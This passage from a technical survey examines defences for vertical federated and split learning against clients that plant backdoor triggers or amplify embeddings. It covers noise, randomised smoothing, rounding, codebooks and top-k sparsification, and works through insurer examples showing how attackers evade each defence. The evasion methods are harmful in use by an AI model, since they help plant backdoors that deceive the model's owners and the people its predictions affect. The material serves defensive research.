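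Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they normalised each party's embedding. They tested their replay and generation attacks with poisoning, as well as a "scale attack", which multiplies the embedding of a random target-class sample by a factor such as 10. On BANK, a set of company bankruptcy records, the generation attack's success rate fell from over 99% to 30% when the attacker had 10% of the features. On MNIST, with 30% of the features, it fell from 85% to 0%, and the success rates of the other two attacks also dropped sharply. But attackers with more than half the features remained successful.

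Normalisation also hurts the generation attack by spreading each of the attacker's small test changes across the whole vector, which gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the direction it needs. An attacker who learned the weights some other way would not have this problem.

The figures also suggest that Qiu and colleagues counted only samples from the original class when calculating success, although their formula counts every test sample. Under the formula, even an attack with no effect should score about 50% on BANK, where the classes were balanced, and about 10% on MNIST, but the rates were 30% and 0%. If so, fewer of the successes without a defence were accidental than the formula implies.

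Qiu and colleagues do not report main-task accuracy under normalisation, so their test cannot show whether the protection was free.

Qiu and colleagues do discuss accuracy for dropout, a kind of noise that sets random values inside the top model to zero. With 30% of the features, the generation attack almost failed on the three image datasets, but main-task accuracy fell rapidly as the dropout probability rose. On BANK and the advertising dataset Criteo, dropout had little effect, and at a probability of 0.9 the replay and scale attacks did better than before. They suspect this is because dropout also weakened the honest party's features, giving the attacker's features more relative influence.

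### VILLAIN under noise, flipping and smoothing

Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN against random noise on the embeddings, with triggers covering 16, 32 or 64 entries. Across their six datasets, main-task accuracy fell faster than the attack success rate as the noise increased. They label the five noise levels only as 1 to 5, which makes it hard to compare the noise with the size of the embeddings. But the result agrees with the calculation above, in which many small shifts survive noise that damages ordinary predictions.

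They also tried swapping the left and right halves of the attacker's embedding. The ranges in this table cover the three trigger lengths, while the figures without a defence come from their main experiment.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, halves swapped | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 72.7–91.3% | 96.1% | 72.2–84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 81.6–98.1% | 76.9% | 51.3–58.4% |
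| ImageNette | 92.8% | 59.4–90.1% | 71.5% | 51.5–56.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.6% | 97.6–99.7% | 62.8% | 46.1–52.6% |
| Bank marketing | 97.8% | 64.4–85.1% | 90.0% | 82.3–92.7% |
| Credit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.4% | 60.3–75.7% |

On most datasets, swapping greatly reduced accuracy but only modestly reduced attack success. The exception was the bank-marketing data. With triggers of 16 and 64 entries, the ASR fell to about 65% while accuracy stayed above 90%, at least as high as without the defence. This is some evidence that a crude change to embeddings can weaken an attack without reducing accuracy. However, the attack still succeeded most of the time, and the server swapped only the attacker's embedding, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

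Swapping was also a weak test for the longest trigger. VILLAIN's pattern of two positive values followed by two negative ones repeats every four entries. If the trigger covers all 64 entries, exchanging the two 32-entry halves scrambles the honest part of the embedding but leaves the trigger unchanged.

Another of their tests smoothed each embedding by mixing every entry with its two neighbours. In the strongest version, each entry kept 20% of its own value and took 40% from each neighbour. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 37.9%, but the ASR only fell from 100% to 91.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.2% and the ASR from 98.4% to 95.9%.

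This result is striking given the shape of the trigger. Except at the ends of the vector, each entry of a full-length trigger has one positive and one negative neighbour, which cancel, so the strongest smoothing cuts the trigger to a fifth of its size. If the server also smoothed embeddings during training, its model could have learned to respond to the smaller trigger. Otherwise, the original trigger was much stronger than the backdoor needed.

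### Noise tests with a different attacker or target

Some other tests add noise somewhere other than the embeddings. In *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is the server, which plants a backdoor in its own part of the network after training. The client adds Gaussian noise to its training data as a defence. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, while the ASR ranged from 68.5% to 86.5%, compared with 75.4% to 81.4% without noise. This failure is unsurprising, because the server can edit its network after training on the noisy data, and we can learn little from it about noise that a server adds to a client's embeddings.

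*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Clients added noise to the gradients and representations they uploaded, and the server ran a separate backdoor defence. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, noise with a variance of 0.1 lowered the ASR from 0.7% to zero in one setting and accuracy from 99.7% to 98.3%. A variance of 1 lowered accuracy to 87.3%. The other defence had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the noise could reduce the ASR only slightly. The paper attributes the reduction to noise slowing the learning of backdoor samples, which helps a defence based on stopping training early.

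In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the server significantly reduced the VILLAIN attack's success by adding noise to the gradients it returned, rather than to the embeddings. Noise in the gradients interferes with label inference.

### Randomised smoothing

If the server makes a single prediction from a noisy embedding, the noise can give an honest applicant the wrong result. In randomised smoothing, the server instead makes many copies of the embedding, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs them all through the top model and returns the most common class. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes this as constructing a new "smooth" classifier from an arbitrary one.

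The vote comes with a guarantee. If noisy copies give the winning class with probability p, which must exceed one half, then no change to the embedding shorter than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and r is called the certified radius. As *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) makes clear, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original. Both works study horizontal federated learning, where the attacker alters a test input. The same mathematics applies to embeddings, and the server can make all the noisy copies itself without asking the clients for anything more.

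In the insurance example, the insurer rejects 74% of noisy copies of the honest embedding at σ = 1, so r is 0.63. The trigger (1.2, 1.2, 0, 0) has length 1.70, which is outside this radius. To guarantee a rejection despite any trigger of that length, the insurer would need to reject at least 95.5% of the noisy copies.

Voting makes honest predictions reliable again, but it also makes the attack reliable. The insurer approves 69% of noisy copies of the manipulated embedding, so "approve" wins the vote. With a linear top model like this one, smoothing leaves every decision as it was without noise. Smoothing can do more for a neural network, where an attacker may have found a small region of embeddings that produce the wrong class. A backdoor that responds to a wide range of altered triggers, as VILLAIN's does, probably occupies a larger region, so noise is less likely to move an embedding out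 of it.

The server also has to calculate r around the embedding it receives, which may already contain the trigger. The doubled trigger would get a certified radius of 1.64 for "approve", much larger than the honest applicant's radius for "reject". The certificate is therefore useful only if the server knows how far the client could have moved the embedding. A length limit bounds this distance, because two embeddings of length 1.01 or less can be at most 2.02 apart. At σ = 1, a vote of at least 97.8% would show that no manipulation by that client could have changed the decision.

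Long triggers require a lot of noise. The server estimates p from 1,000 copies, and even if they all agree, it can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 99.3%, which caps r at about 2.46σ. A VILLAIN trigger covering 64 entries has length 3.2δ, so a guarantee against it requires a unanimous vote and noise at least 1.3 times the natural variation in those entries. That much noise will make the top model misclassify some honest samples and leave many others with too small a majority for a useful guarantee.

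*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) tested randomised smoothing on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, against an attacker who chooses which clients to corrupt. Smoothing reduced the success of an attack aimed at a particular class. It made little difference to an attack aimed at any wrong answer, although that attack was run at a lower strength setting. Against this second attack, an autoencoder trained to rebuild clean embeddings cut attack success by 35% to 72%.

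### Would removing the noise restore the trigger?

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that noise-injection defences often degrade model performance. *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals* (Xu, Maity and colleagues, 2026) proposes two techniques to recover the lost accuracy, scaling the noisy vectors and randomly masking parts of them. With these techniques, split learning tolerated high noise levels and reached almost the same accuracy as without noise. It also resisted a data-reconstruction attack better than it did with simple noise.

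Xu and colleagues were protecting training data from reconstruction, so their result only seems to contradict the idea that noise must reduce accuracy. Their techniques aim to estimate the embedding before noise was added. If a malicious client adds a trigger t to an honest embedding e, that embedding is e + t, so an accurate estimate would restore the trigger too.

Neither technique has an obvious way to separate the honest entries from the trigger. Scaling multiplies both by the same factor. Random masking is as likely to remove an honest entry as one that carries the trigger, and VILLAIN's attacker already trains the server on triggers with missing entries and varying sizes. I therefore expect denoising to restore much of the attack's success along with the accuracy, though an experiment with a malicious client could prove this wrong.

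A denoiser can avoid the problem if it uses information that the attacker does not control. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses an autoencoder that discards embeddings it identifies as malicious and rebuilds them from the other clients' embeddings. The trigger is then no longer in the input, so even a perfect reconstruction would not bring it back.

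## Rounding embeddings to a few values

Rounding an embedding can erase a small manipulation completely, but it can also enlarge one, and the client can still choose any vector made of allowed values. Compression researchers have measured how much rounding reduces accuracy, but very few tests have used a client that manipulates its embeddings.

### Four ways to round

Uniform rounding spaces the allowed values evenly, a step Δ apart:

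Q(x) = Δ × round(x/Δ)

The rounding error is at most Δ/2. *Trainable Bitwise Soft Quantization for Input Feature Compression* (2026) splits rounding into an encoder, which turns each value into a whole number, and a decoder, which turns that number back into an allowed value. A b-bit number can label 2ᵇ values, so 4 bits allow 16 values and take an eighth of the space of the usual 32-bit entry.

Stochastic rounding rounds each entry to one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. With Δ = 0.5, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0 with probability 60% and 0.5 with probability 40%, so its average is still 0.2. *SplitLite* (2026) uses this method to compress the data that clients and servers exchange in split learning. Stochastic rounding has the same weakness as noise, because it preserves the trigger's average effect. With Δ = 0.5, the insurer would still approve the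 embedding with the original trigger 96% of the time.

One-bit rounding keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. *HashVFL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by some of the researchers behind the replay attack, builds a vertical federated learning system around this rounding to stop a server from reconstructing clients' data.

Vector quantisation rounds several entries of an embedding together. It uses a learned codebook of K vectors, and the client sends the index of the vector closest to its embedding. Long embeddings are usually cut into slices, each with its own index.

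| Method | Bits for an embedding with d entries | Typical (root-mean-square) error per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, b bits | b × d | 0.29Δ |
| Stochastic, b bits | b × d | 0.41Δ |
| One-bit | d | 0.64, for bell-curve entries with standard deviation 1 |
| Codebook of K vectors | log₂K, or log₂K per slice | Depends on how well the codebook fits the data |

### Training through a rounding step

Rounding interferes with training because a tiny change to an entry usually leaves its rounded value the same. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule gives the client a gradient of zero. The usual solution, the straight-through gradient, ignores the rounding step when calculating gradients:

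∂L/∂E₁ ≈ ∂L/∂Q(E₁)

In the insurance example, the honest embedding (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1) rounds to (1, −0.5, 0, 0) in steps of 0.5. The insurer calculates its prediction and gradient from the rounded vector. The wearable maker then updates its bottom model as if that gradient had been calculated from the original embedding.

This approximation often requires additional measures. In *Privacy-Aware Distributed Machine Learning*, Madill (2025) adds a penalty that keeps embeddings close to the allowed values. Qiu and colleagues normalise each entry so that about half the samples in a batch fall on each side of zero. This normalisation raised accuracy from 60.4% to 70.8% with 4-bit codes on CIFAR-10.

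The server must also choose one scheme before training. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each client chose its own compression, the shared server model would receive unfamiliar inputs that destabilise it.

Rounding embeddings does not hide labels from a malicious client. In the example, the returned gradient is still (p − y)w, so its length and direction reveal much the same information as they would without rounding.

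### When a manipulation survives

The table shows the applicant's score for five vectors that the wearable maker could send, with the insurer's weights held fixed. A positive score means approval.

| Vector sent | No rounding | Steps of 0.5 | One-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest embedding | −1.00 | −1.05 | −2.05 |
| Embedding with the trigger | +0.80 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Approved customer's embedding | +0.80 | +0.95 | +1.95 |
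| Average of the "approve" class | −0.15 | −0.30 | +1.95 |
| Honest embedding with its negative entries raised to 0 | −0.50 | −0.55 | +1.95 |

Rounding to steps of 0.5 makes the trigger slightly stronger because it raises the second entry from 0.8 to 1. One-bit rounding narrowly stops the trigger. It gives the large first entry the same magnitude as the others, and the fourth entry stays negative.

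But a client that sends (1, 1, 1, 1) gets a score of +1.95. It can find this vector without knowing the insurer's weights, because the approved customer's embedding and the class average both round to it. Without rounding, the triggerless attacker had to amplify the class average to win approval. Here, rounding amplifies it for the attacker. Retraining the top model on one-bit codes would change the scores, but the model would still have to approve the codes that approved customers typically send.

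The last row shows how rounding can enlarge a small change. Raising −0.4 and −0.1 to zero moves the embedding by only 0.41, compared with 1.70 for the trigger, yet it flips two signs. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) exploits a similar effect by planting backdoors that activate when a victim rounds the model itself. On CIFAR-10, these backdoors succeeded 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time at 4 bits.

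Uniform rounding is guaranteed to remove a change smaller than half a step only if the honest entry is already an allowed value. With a step of 1, adding 0.4 to an entry of 0 has no effect, but adding 0.4 to an entry of 0.2 moves its rounded value from 0 to 1. If honest entries are spread evenly between the allowed values, a shift t smaller than the step Δ changes the rounded value with probability t/Δ. Each such change is a whole step, so the average change is still t.

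A long trigger can keep almost all of its total shift after rounding. With 64 entries and a rounding step equal to their typical standard deviation δ, VILLAIN's shift of 0.4δ per entry moves about 26 entries by a whole step and leaves the other 38 unchanged. The total shift is still about 25.6δ, the same as without rounding.

One-bit rounding weakens the trigger only a little more. If honest entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, VILLAIN's shift flips about ten of 64 signs. The trigger keeps about 78% of its strength relative to the natural variation in the codes. As with noise, the server could learn to respond to the altered trigger.

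Moderate rounding is unlikely to disrupt the triggerless attack either. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that their attack worked best when the client added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation half that of the embedding. Uniform rounding produces a typical error of that size only when the rounding step reaches about 1.7 times the embedding's standard deviation.

A codebook can replace a manipulated embedding with a genuine one. Suppose it contains the approved customer's embedding, (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and a typical rejected one, (0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.2). The embedding with the trigger is closer to the approved customer's, so the insurer uses the approved customer's embedding instead and gets a score of +0.80. *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise* (2022) states more generally that a codebook cancels a disturbance only if the disturbed features stay near their original code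 vector.

Rounding can still limit a client's influence if the allowed values have a fixed range. With steps of 0.5 between −1 and 1, the trigger becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) and its score drops to +0.45. That is still an approval, but the range caps the client's contribution, as a length limit does. The cap here is 3.0, the sum of the insurer's weights.

Some compression schemes lose this protection because they let the client set the range. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) divides an embedding into blocks, rescales each block using its own minimum and maximum, and sends the scales along with the rounded values. A malicious client could report a much larger scale than its data justified. The server would have to fix the range itself to keep the values capped.

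### The cost in accuracy

Rounding to 4 bits or more usually reduces accuracy only slightly when the system is trained with the rounding in place. *TSFLora* (2026) compared 2, 4 and 8 bits per entry in split fine-tuning, compressing 32-bit entries by factors of 16, 8 and 4. Accuracy rose with the number of bits but levelled off beyond 4. The loss of accuracy at 2 bits was larger when the split was near either end of the network.

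Other systems vary the precision within an embedding. *AMAQ* (2025) gives more bits to important features and tests language models at 3 and 4 bits. *SL-FAC* (2026) gives more bits to frequency components that carry more energy, since rounding useful information too coarsely harms performance. An attacker would probably target the same important features, so the extra precision could also help the attack.

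Madill uses a small network to shrink the embedding, then keeps only the sign of each remaining value, which takes less than one bit per original entry. The CIFAR-10 rows below use his pretrained version. Without pretraining, accuracy was 82.6% at about 0.2 bits per original entry.

| Source | Dataset | Rounded representation | Accuracy with rounding | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madill | CIFAR-10 | 0.203 bits per original entry | 86.19% | 86.88% |
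| Madill | CIFAR-10 | 0.051 bits per original entry | 83.04% | 86.88% |
| Madill | CelebA (faces) | 0.046 bits per original entry | 92.37% | 91.90% |
| Madill | CelebA (faces) | 0.011 bits per original entry | 90.52% | 91.90% |
| Madill | MNIST | 0.107 bits per original entry | 96.05% | 98.93% |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 signs per client | 70.83% | 76.22% |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32 signs per client | 76.14% | 76.22% |
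| Qiu and colleagues | MNIST | 4 signs per client | 97.75% | 98.99% |

Tasks with more classes need longer codes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Qiu and colleagues found that 8-bit codes reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while 32-bit and 64-bit codes reduced it by less than one.

They also report that rounding raised accuracy on company bankruptcy records from 50.3% to 69.3%. But they had balanced the two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. The unrounded model had learned almost nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rounding.

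Adding enough noise to one-bit codes to hinder an attacker also lowers accuracy. Qiu and colleagues added Laplace noise to each sign and then took the sign again, which flips it with probability ½exp(−ε/2). At ε = 10, this flips only one sign in 300, too few to hinder an attacker. At ε = 2, it flips 18% of them, which leaves 63% of the attacker's average influence on each entry. On CIFAR-10 with 16-bit codes, ε = 2 lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 68.7%, and ε = 1 lowered it to 47.1%.

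### Tests against manipulated embeddings

The only direct test appears to be a small one in *HashVFL*. The attacker knew the whole model and used its gradients to alter embeddings step by step at prediction time, without planting a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues counted how many of 100 samples from other classes the model assigned to class 0 after the embeddings were altered. They used 16-bit codes, which gave a main-task accuracy of 98.4% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

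| Dataset | Largest change per entry | Step size of the attack | ASR without rounding | ASR with one-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 85% | 0% |
| MNIST | 1 | 1 | 74% | 64% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.1 | 1% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.1 | 76% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 66% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 98% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1 | 95% | 64% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that rounding makes the system more robust, at least against changes smaller than 1. However, the 0% success rates probably reflect a weak attack. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2, the attacker could reach the same embeddings whichever step size it used, yet it succeeded 0% of the time with small steps and 64% with large ones. The small steps probably never moved enough entries across the boundary between −1 and +1.

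The MNIST results raise a similar doubt. Without rounding, doubling the permitted change cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 1%. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a well-tuned attack would not get worse. The paper gives no baseline success rate, but it would be about 3% if the CIFAR-10 model's errors were spread evenly across classes. The rates of 64% and 85% are therefore mostly due to the attack.

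No comparable test of rounded embeddings against a planted backdoor seems to exist. Rounding is not among the four general-purpose defences in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, which are normalisation and dropout for embeddings, and noise and pruning for gradients. Qiu and colleagues did not test rounding against their replay and generation attacks either.

Results on a related problem are more encouraging. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) puts a codebook of 128 vectors inside a network that identifies six types of radio signal. The codebook lowered accuracy on clean signals from 100% to 99.47%. When an attacker who knew the model made small changes to the signals, accuracy was about 90% with the codebook and 33% without it. That attacker could change each input value by at most 0.1,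 whereas a malicious client can send any code vector.

Image researchers had already found that rounding can look like a stronger defence than it is. In 2017, Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours in an image or blurs it slightly, then compares the model's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests that someone has tampered with the image. The method detected most of the attacks they tried, but later that year Warren He and colleagues designed an attack specifically to evade it and succeeded with small changes to the images.

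In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described a general way to attack models protected by steps such as rounding. The attacker applies the real rounding step when making a prediction but ignores it when calculating gradients, just as honest clients do in training. They used this method to defeat a defence that reduced images' colour depth. A malicious client may not need gradients, because it can replay a stored embedding.

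## Keeping only the largest entries of an embedding

Top-k sparsification sets all but the k largest entries of an embedding to zero. It is a weak defence against a large trigger because it keeps large values, and the attacker chooses the trigger's size.

The operation multiplies the embedding by a mask m, which has a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for each entry to drop:

ẽ = m ⊙ e

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of m by the matching entry of e. If the embedding has d entries, the share kept is k/d. With k = 2, the honest applicant's embedding (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1) has the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and becomes (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0).

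The same mask applies to the returned gradient:

∂L/∂e = m ⊙ ∂L/∂ẽ

In the insurance example, the wearable maker receives (p − y) × (0.5, 1, 0, 0), so its bottom model gets no training signal for the last two entries from this applicant. This could disrupt label inference based on gradient direction, since two approved customers with different masks would have nonzero gradients in different entries. BadVFL would avoid this problem because its attacker substitutes the same known sample for every candidate it tests, so the masks are identical.

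In systems that use top-k to save bandwidth, the client selects the entries. In *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the client sends k values and their positions. This format prevents a malicious client from sending more than k entries, but the client can still choose any k entries. A server that receives whole embeddings can make the selection itself.

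### Keeping some smaller entries

Top-k can leave parts of the client's network untrained. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that keeps only the larger of its embedding's two entries. Only one sample could train the second entry, but the entry starts out too small to be kept for that sample. It therefore gets no gradient and stays small, and the model keeps misclassifying the sample.

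Their solution, randomised top-k, picks the k entries one at a time. Each pick comes from the k largest entries with probability 1 − α and from the rest with probability α, where α is usually 0.05 or 0.1. *Quantized-Tinyllava* describes a variant that always keeps the k most important entries and adds each of the others with a small probability.

Dropout zeroes each entry with the same probability, regardless of its size. Zheng and colleagues equate it with α = 1, but their formula would then pick only the smaller entries. Every entry is equally likely to be picked first when α = 1 − k/d.

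The randomness in randomised top-k does little against a trigger. Zheng and colleagues use it only in training and switch to ordinary top-k for predictions, which is when the attacker needs its large entries to be kept. Even in training, α = 0.1 would drop only about a tenth of the largest entries, and VILLAIN's attacker already deletes random parts of its own trigger.

### The attacker sets the size

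The table shows the rejected applicant's score for several vectors, with the insurer's weights held fixed. A positive score means approval.

| Vector sent | All entries | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest embedding | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Original trigger, 1.2 added to each of the first two entries | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2.4 added to the second entry only | +1.40 | +1.40 | +0.95 |
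| Approved customer's embedding | +0.80 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Average of the "approve" class, multiplied by 1.5 | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Average of the "approve" class, multiplied by 4 | +2.55 | +1.35 | +0.15 |

With k = 2, neither the honest score nor the score with the original trigger changes. The two dropped entries contribute +0.10 and −0.10, which cancel, and the trigger is in the two entries that remain.

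With k = 1, the original trigger only reaches the boundary, because the insurer discards half of it. The attacker can instead put the whole 2.4 into the second entry. It does not need to know the insurer's weights, since adding 2.4 to any one of the four entries would win approval. The manipulated embedding is also no more conspicuous, since its length is 2.20, slightly less than the 2.26 of the embedding with the original trigger.

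Top-k also does not limit amplification. Multiplying an embedding by 4 leaves its mask unchanged and makes every surviving entry four times as large. The triggerless attacker can therefore make up for the dropped entries by choosing a larger multiplier.

A length limit would close this loophole, and the two defences restrict manipulation more together than either does alone. With a limit C, the client can contribute at most C times the length of the vector formed by the server's k largest weights. For C = 1.01 and k = 1, that is 1.01, just short of the 1.05 needed to get this applicant approved, whereas the length limit alone allowed 1.60. But if the insurer selects the largest entry and then applies the limit, the approved customer's honest contribution also falls, from 1.85 to 0.51.

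### Spread-out triggers and random masks

Top-k is more useful against a weak trigger spread over many entries. Without top-k, VILLAIN's 64-entry trigger shifts the server's sum by 25.6δ, where δ is the typical standard deviation of one entry. This shift is 3.2 times the sum's natural standard deviation.

If the server keeps only six entries and honest values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the total shift falls to about 9.7δ. The natural variation falls too, so the trigger is still 1.9 times the standard deviation. This is a real reduction, but the server could partly undo it by learning the sparsified trigger during training.

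The attacker could also concentrate its trigger on six entries. Adding about 4.3δ to each would restore the full 25.6δ, and nearly all of it would survive. But that trigger has length 10.5δ, compared with 3.2δ for the original and about 8δ for a typical honest embedding. Here sparsification forces the attacker to make a larger change, which the server could more easily detect or clip.

Unlike top-k sparsification, a random mask works better against the concentrated trigger than against the original one. Suppose the insurer drops each of the wearable maker's entries with probability 50% at prediction time and doubles the remaining entries to compensate. If the health centre's contribution stays the same, the original trigger succeeds 75% of the time and the concentrated one 56%. The insurer would wrongly approve the honest embedding 6% of the time. With noise of σ = 1, the original trigger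 had a similar success rate, 69%, but the insurer wrongly approved the honest embedding 26% of the time.

Random masking works only if the server draws a new mask for each prediction. With a fixed mask, the same entries would be zero in every returned gradient, so the attacker could avoid them. Random masks also give little protection against long, spread-out triggers. VILLAIN's 64-entry trigger would still shift the sum by 25.6δ on average, about 2.3 times the sum's natural standard deviation under dropout.

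### The cost in accuracy

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy with one client supplying the features and another party holding the labels. They split each network at its last layer, so the top model was a single layer, much like the insurer's. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, DBPedia (a text dataset with 219 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (an image dataset with 200 classes). Randomised top-k used α = 0.1.

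| Dataset | Entries kept | Share kept | Top-k | Randomised top-k | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 128 | 2.3% | 62.2% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 of 128 | 4.7% | 61.6% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 of 128 | 10.2% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| DBPedia | 2 of 600 | 0.3% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 93.1% |
| DBPedia | 4 of 600 | 0.7% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| DBPedia | 9 of 600 | 1.5% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
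| DBPedia | 14 of 600 | 2.3% | 90.1% | 91.6% | 93.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, trained from scratch | 2 of 1,280 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, trained from scratch | 4 of 1,280 | 0.3% | 47.2% | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, trained from scratch | 9 of 1,280 | 0.7% | 45.5% | 51.2% | 53.1% |

The losses are small considering how much of the embedding is discarded. On YooChoose, a shopping dataset, there was no loss once the model kept 4 of 300 entries. With 9 entries, the correct item appeared among the model's top 20 suggestions 66.1% of the time, up from 63.6% without compression. But when each method compressed CIFAR-100 embeddings to about an eighth of their size, rounding to 4 bits gave 66.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for ordinary top-k.

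On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary top-k got steadily worse as it kept more entries. Uneven training is probably the cause, since randomised top-k showed no such steady decline. On CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues found that some entries were among the largest for more than 3,500 training images and others for fewer than 500.

That imbalance could also help an attacker. If honest embeddings seldom use an entry, the server trains on few honest examples that would weaken a link between that entry and the target class. A client that put its trigger in that entry during training might need fewer poisoned samples. Zheng and colleagues did not include a malicious client in their accuracy tests, so this is a guess.

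### Why sparsification works better on combined updates

Sparsification has a better record in horizontal federated learning, where clients send updates to a shared model. In *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), each client clips its update to a maximum length before the server averages them. The server then changes only the k model parameters with the largest combined updates, and saves the rest to add to later rounds.

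An attacker can affect the model only if its changes are among the k largest. Honest clients largely determine which parameters have the largest changes, and clipping stops the attacker from outweighing them. Panda and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated devices, 2% of which were malicious and worked together to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 100% of those images with clipping alone and on 4.6% with SparseFed.

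SparseFed lost more accuracy when k was smaller. Without an attack, accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with clipping alone, 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000, and 79.8% with SparseFed at k = 1,000. Panda and colleagues say they used k = 1,000 for CIFAR-10, so the 4.6% result probably came with the larger loss of accuracy.

Attackers responded by targeting parameters that honest clients rarely change. In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the previous round's combined update and changes only the others. Honest training is then less likely to overwrite the backdoor. In a next-word prediction task, Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 11 rounds for an ordinary backdoor.

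Zhang and colleagues found that SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it, even though SparseFed updates the parameters that Neurotoxin avoids. This may be partly because small changes to the same parameter can accumulate in SparseFed's saved updates until they reach the top k. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) also tested an attack against SparseFed, and suggests that sparsity cannot exclude every parameter involved in a backdoor because the attack's updates need not be small.

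Even SparseFed's partial success does not carry over to embeddings. In horizontal federated learning, many clients propose changes to the same parameter, so honest clients' changes can outweigh the attacker's. In the insurance example, only the wearable maker supplies the four entries of its embedding. If the insurer applies top-k to each embedding separately, the trigger is ranked only against the wearable maker's own honest values.

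Applying top-k to the joined embeddings could be worse. Suppose the health centre's largest entry is 0.7 and the insurer keeps the two largest entries overall. With honest embeddings, the insurer keeps one entry from each client, but with the original trigger it keeps 2.1 and 0.8, both from the wearable maker. This removes the health centre's contribution of −1.05, and the score rises to +1.85.

Systems that average embeddings are closer to SparseFed, because every client contributes to the same entries. But they usually have a handful of clients rather than thousands, and without clipping, one client can still dominate the average. A manipulated embedding can also change a prediction immediately, whereas SparseFed limits how small changes to a model build up over many rounds of training.

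### The closest tests on embeddings

No published experiment appears to test top-k on embeddings against a client that manipulates them, and the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues does not include it. The best available evidence comes from related methods.

Qiu and colleagues tested dropout with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. They placed the dropout layer inside the top model, after its activation function, so the attacker's embedding entered the model intact. On the three image datasets, the generation attack failed only as main-task accuracy collapsed, while the replay and scale attacks were unaffected. They suspect that the generation attack failed because the model was by then close to guessing at random. They consider the loss of accuracy unacceptable, since the purpose of collaborating is to get better predictions.

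*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed top-k as a defence for ordinary neural networks, keeping only the k largest values in a layer to protect against altered inputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that small input changes then alter which values survive, so the output jumps and its gradients give an attacker little help. Earlier work had argued that hiding gradients is a fundamental flaw in a defence. The 2020 paper circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, including this one.

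Top-k could make the generation attack look weaker than it is for a similar reason. That attack starts with a vector of zeros and measures the effect of changing one entry by 0.01. Once k entries hold larger values, a change of 0.01 to any other entry has no effect, because top-k removes it. The attack would then be limited to the first k entries it raised, but the attacker could fix this by testing larger changes.

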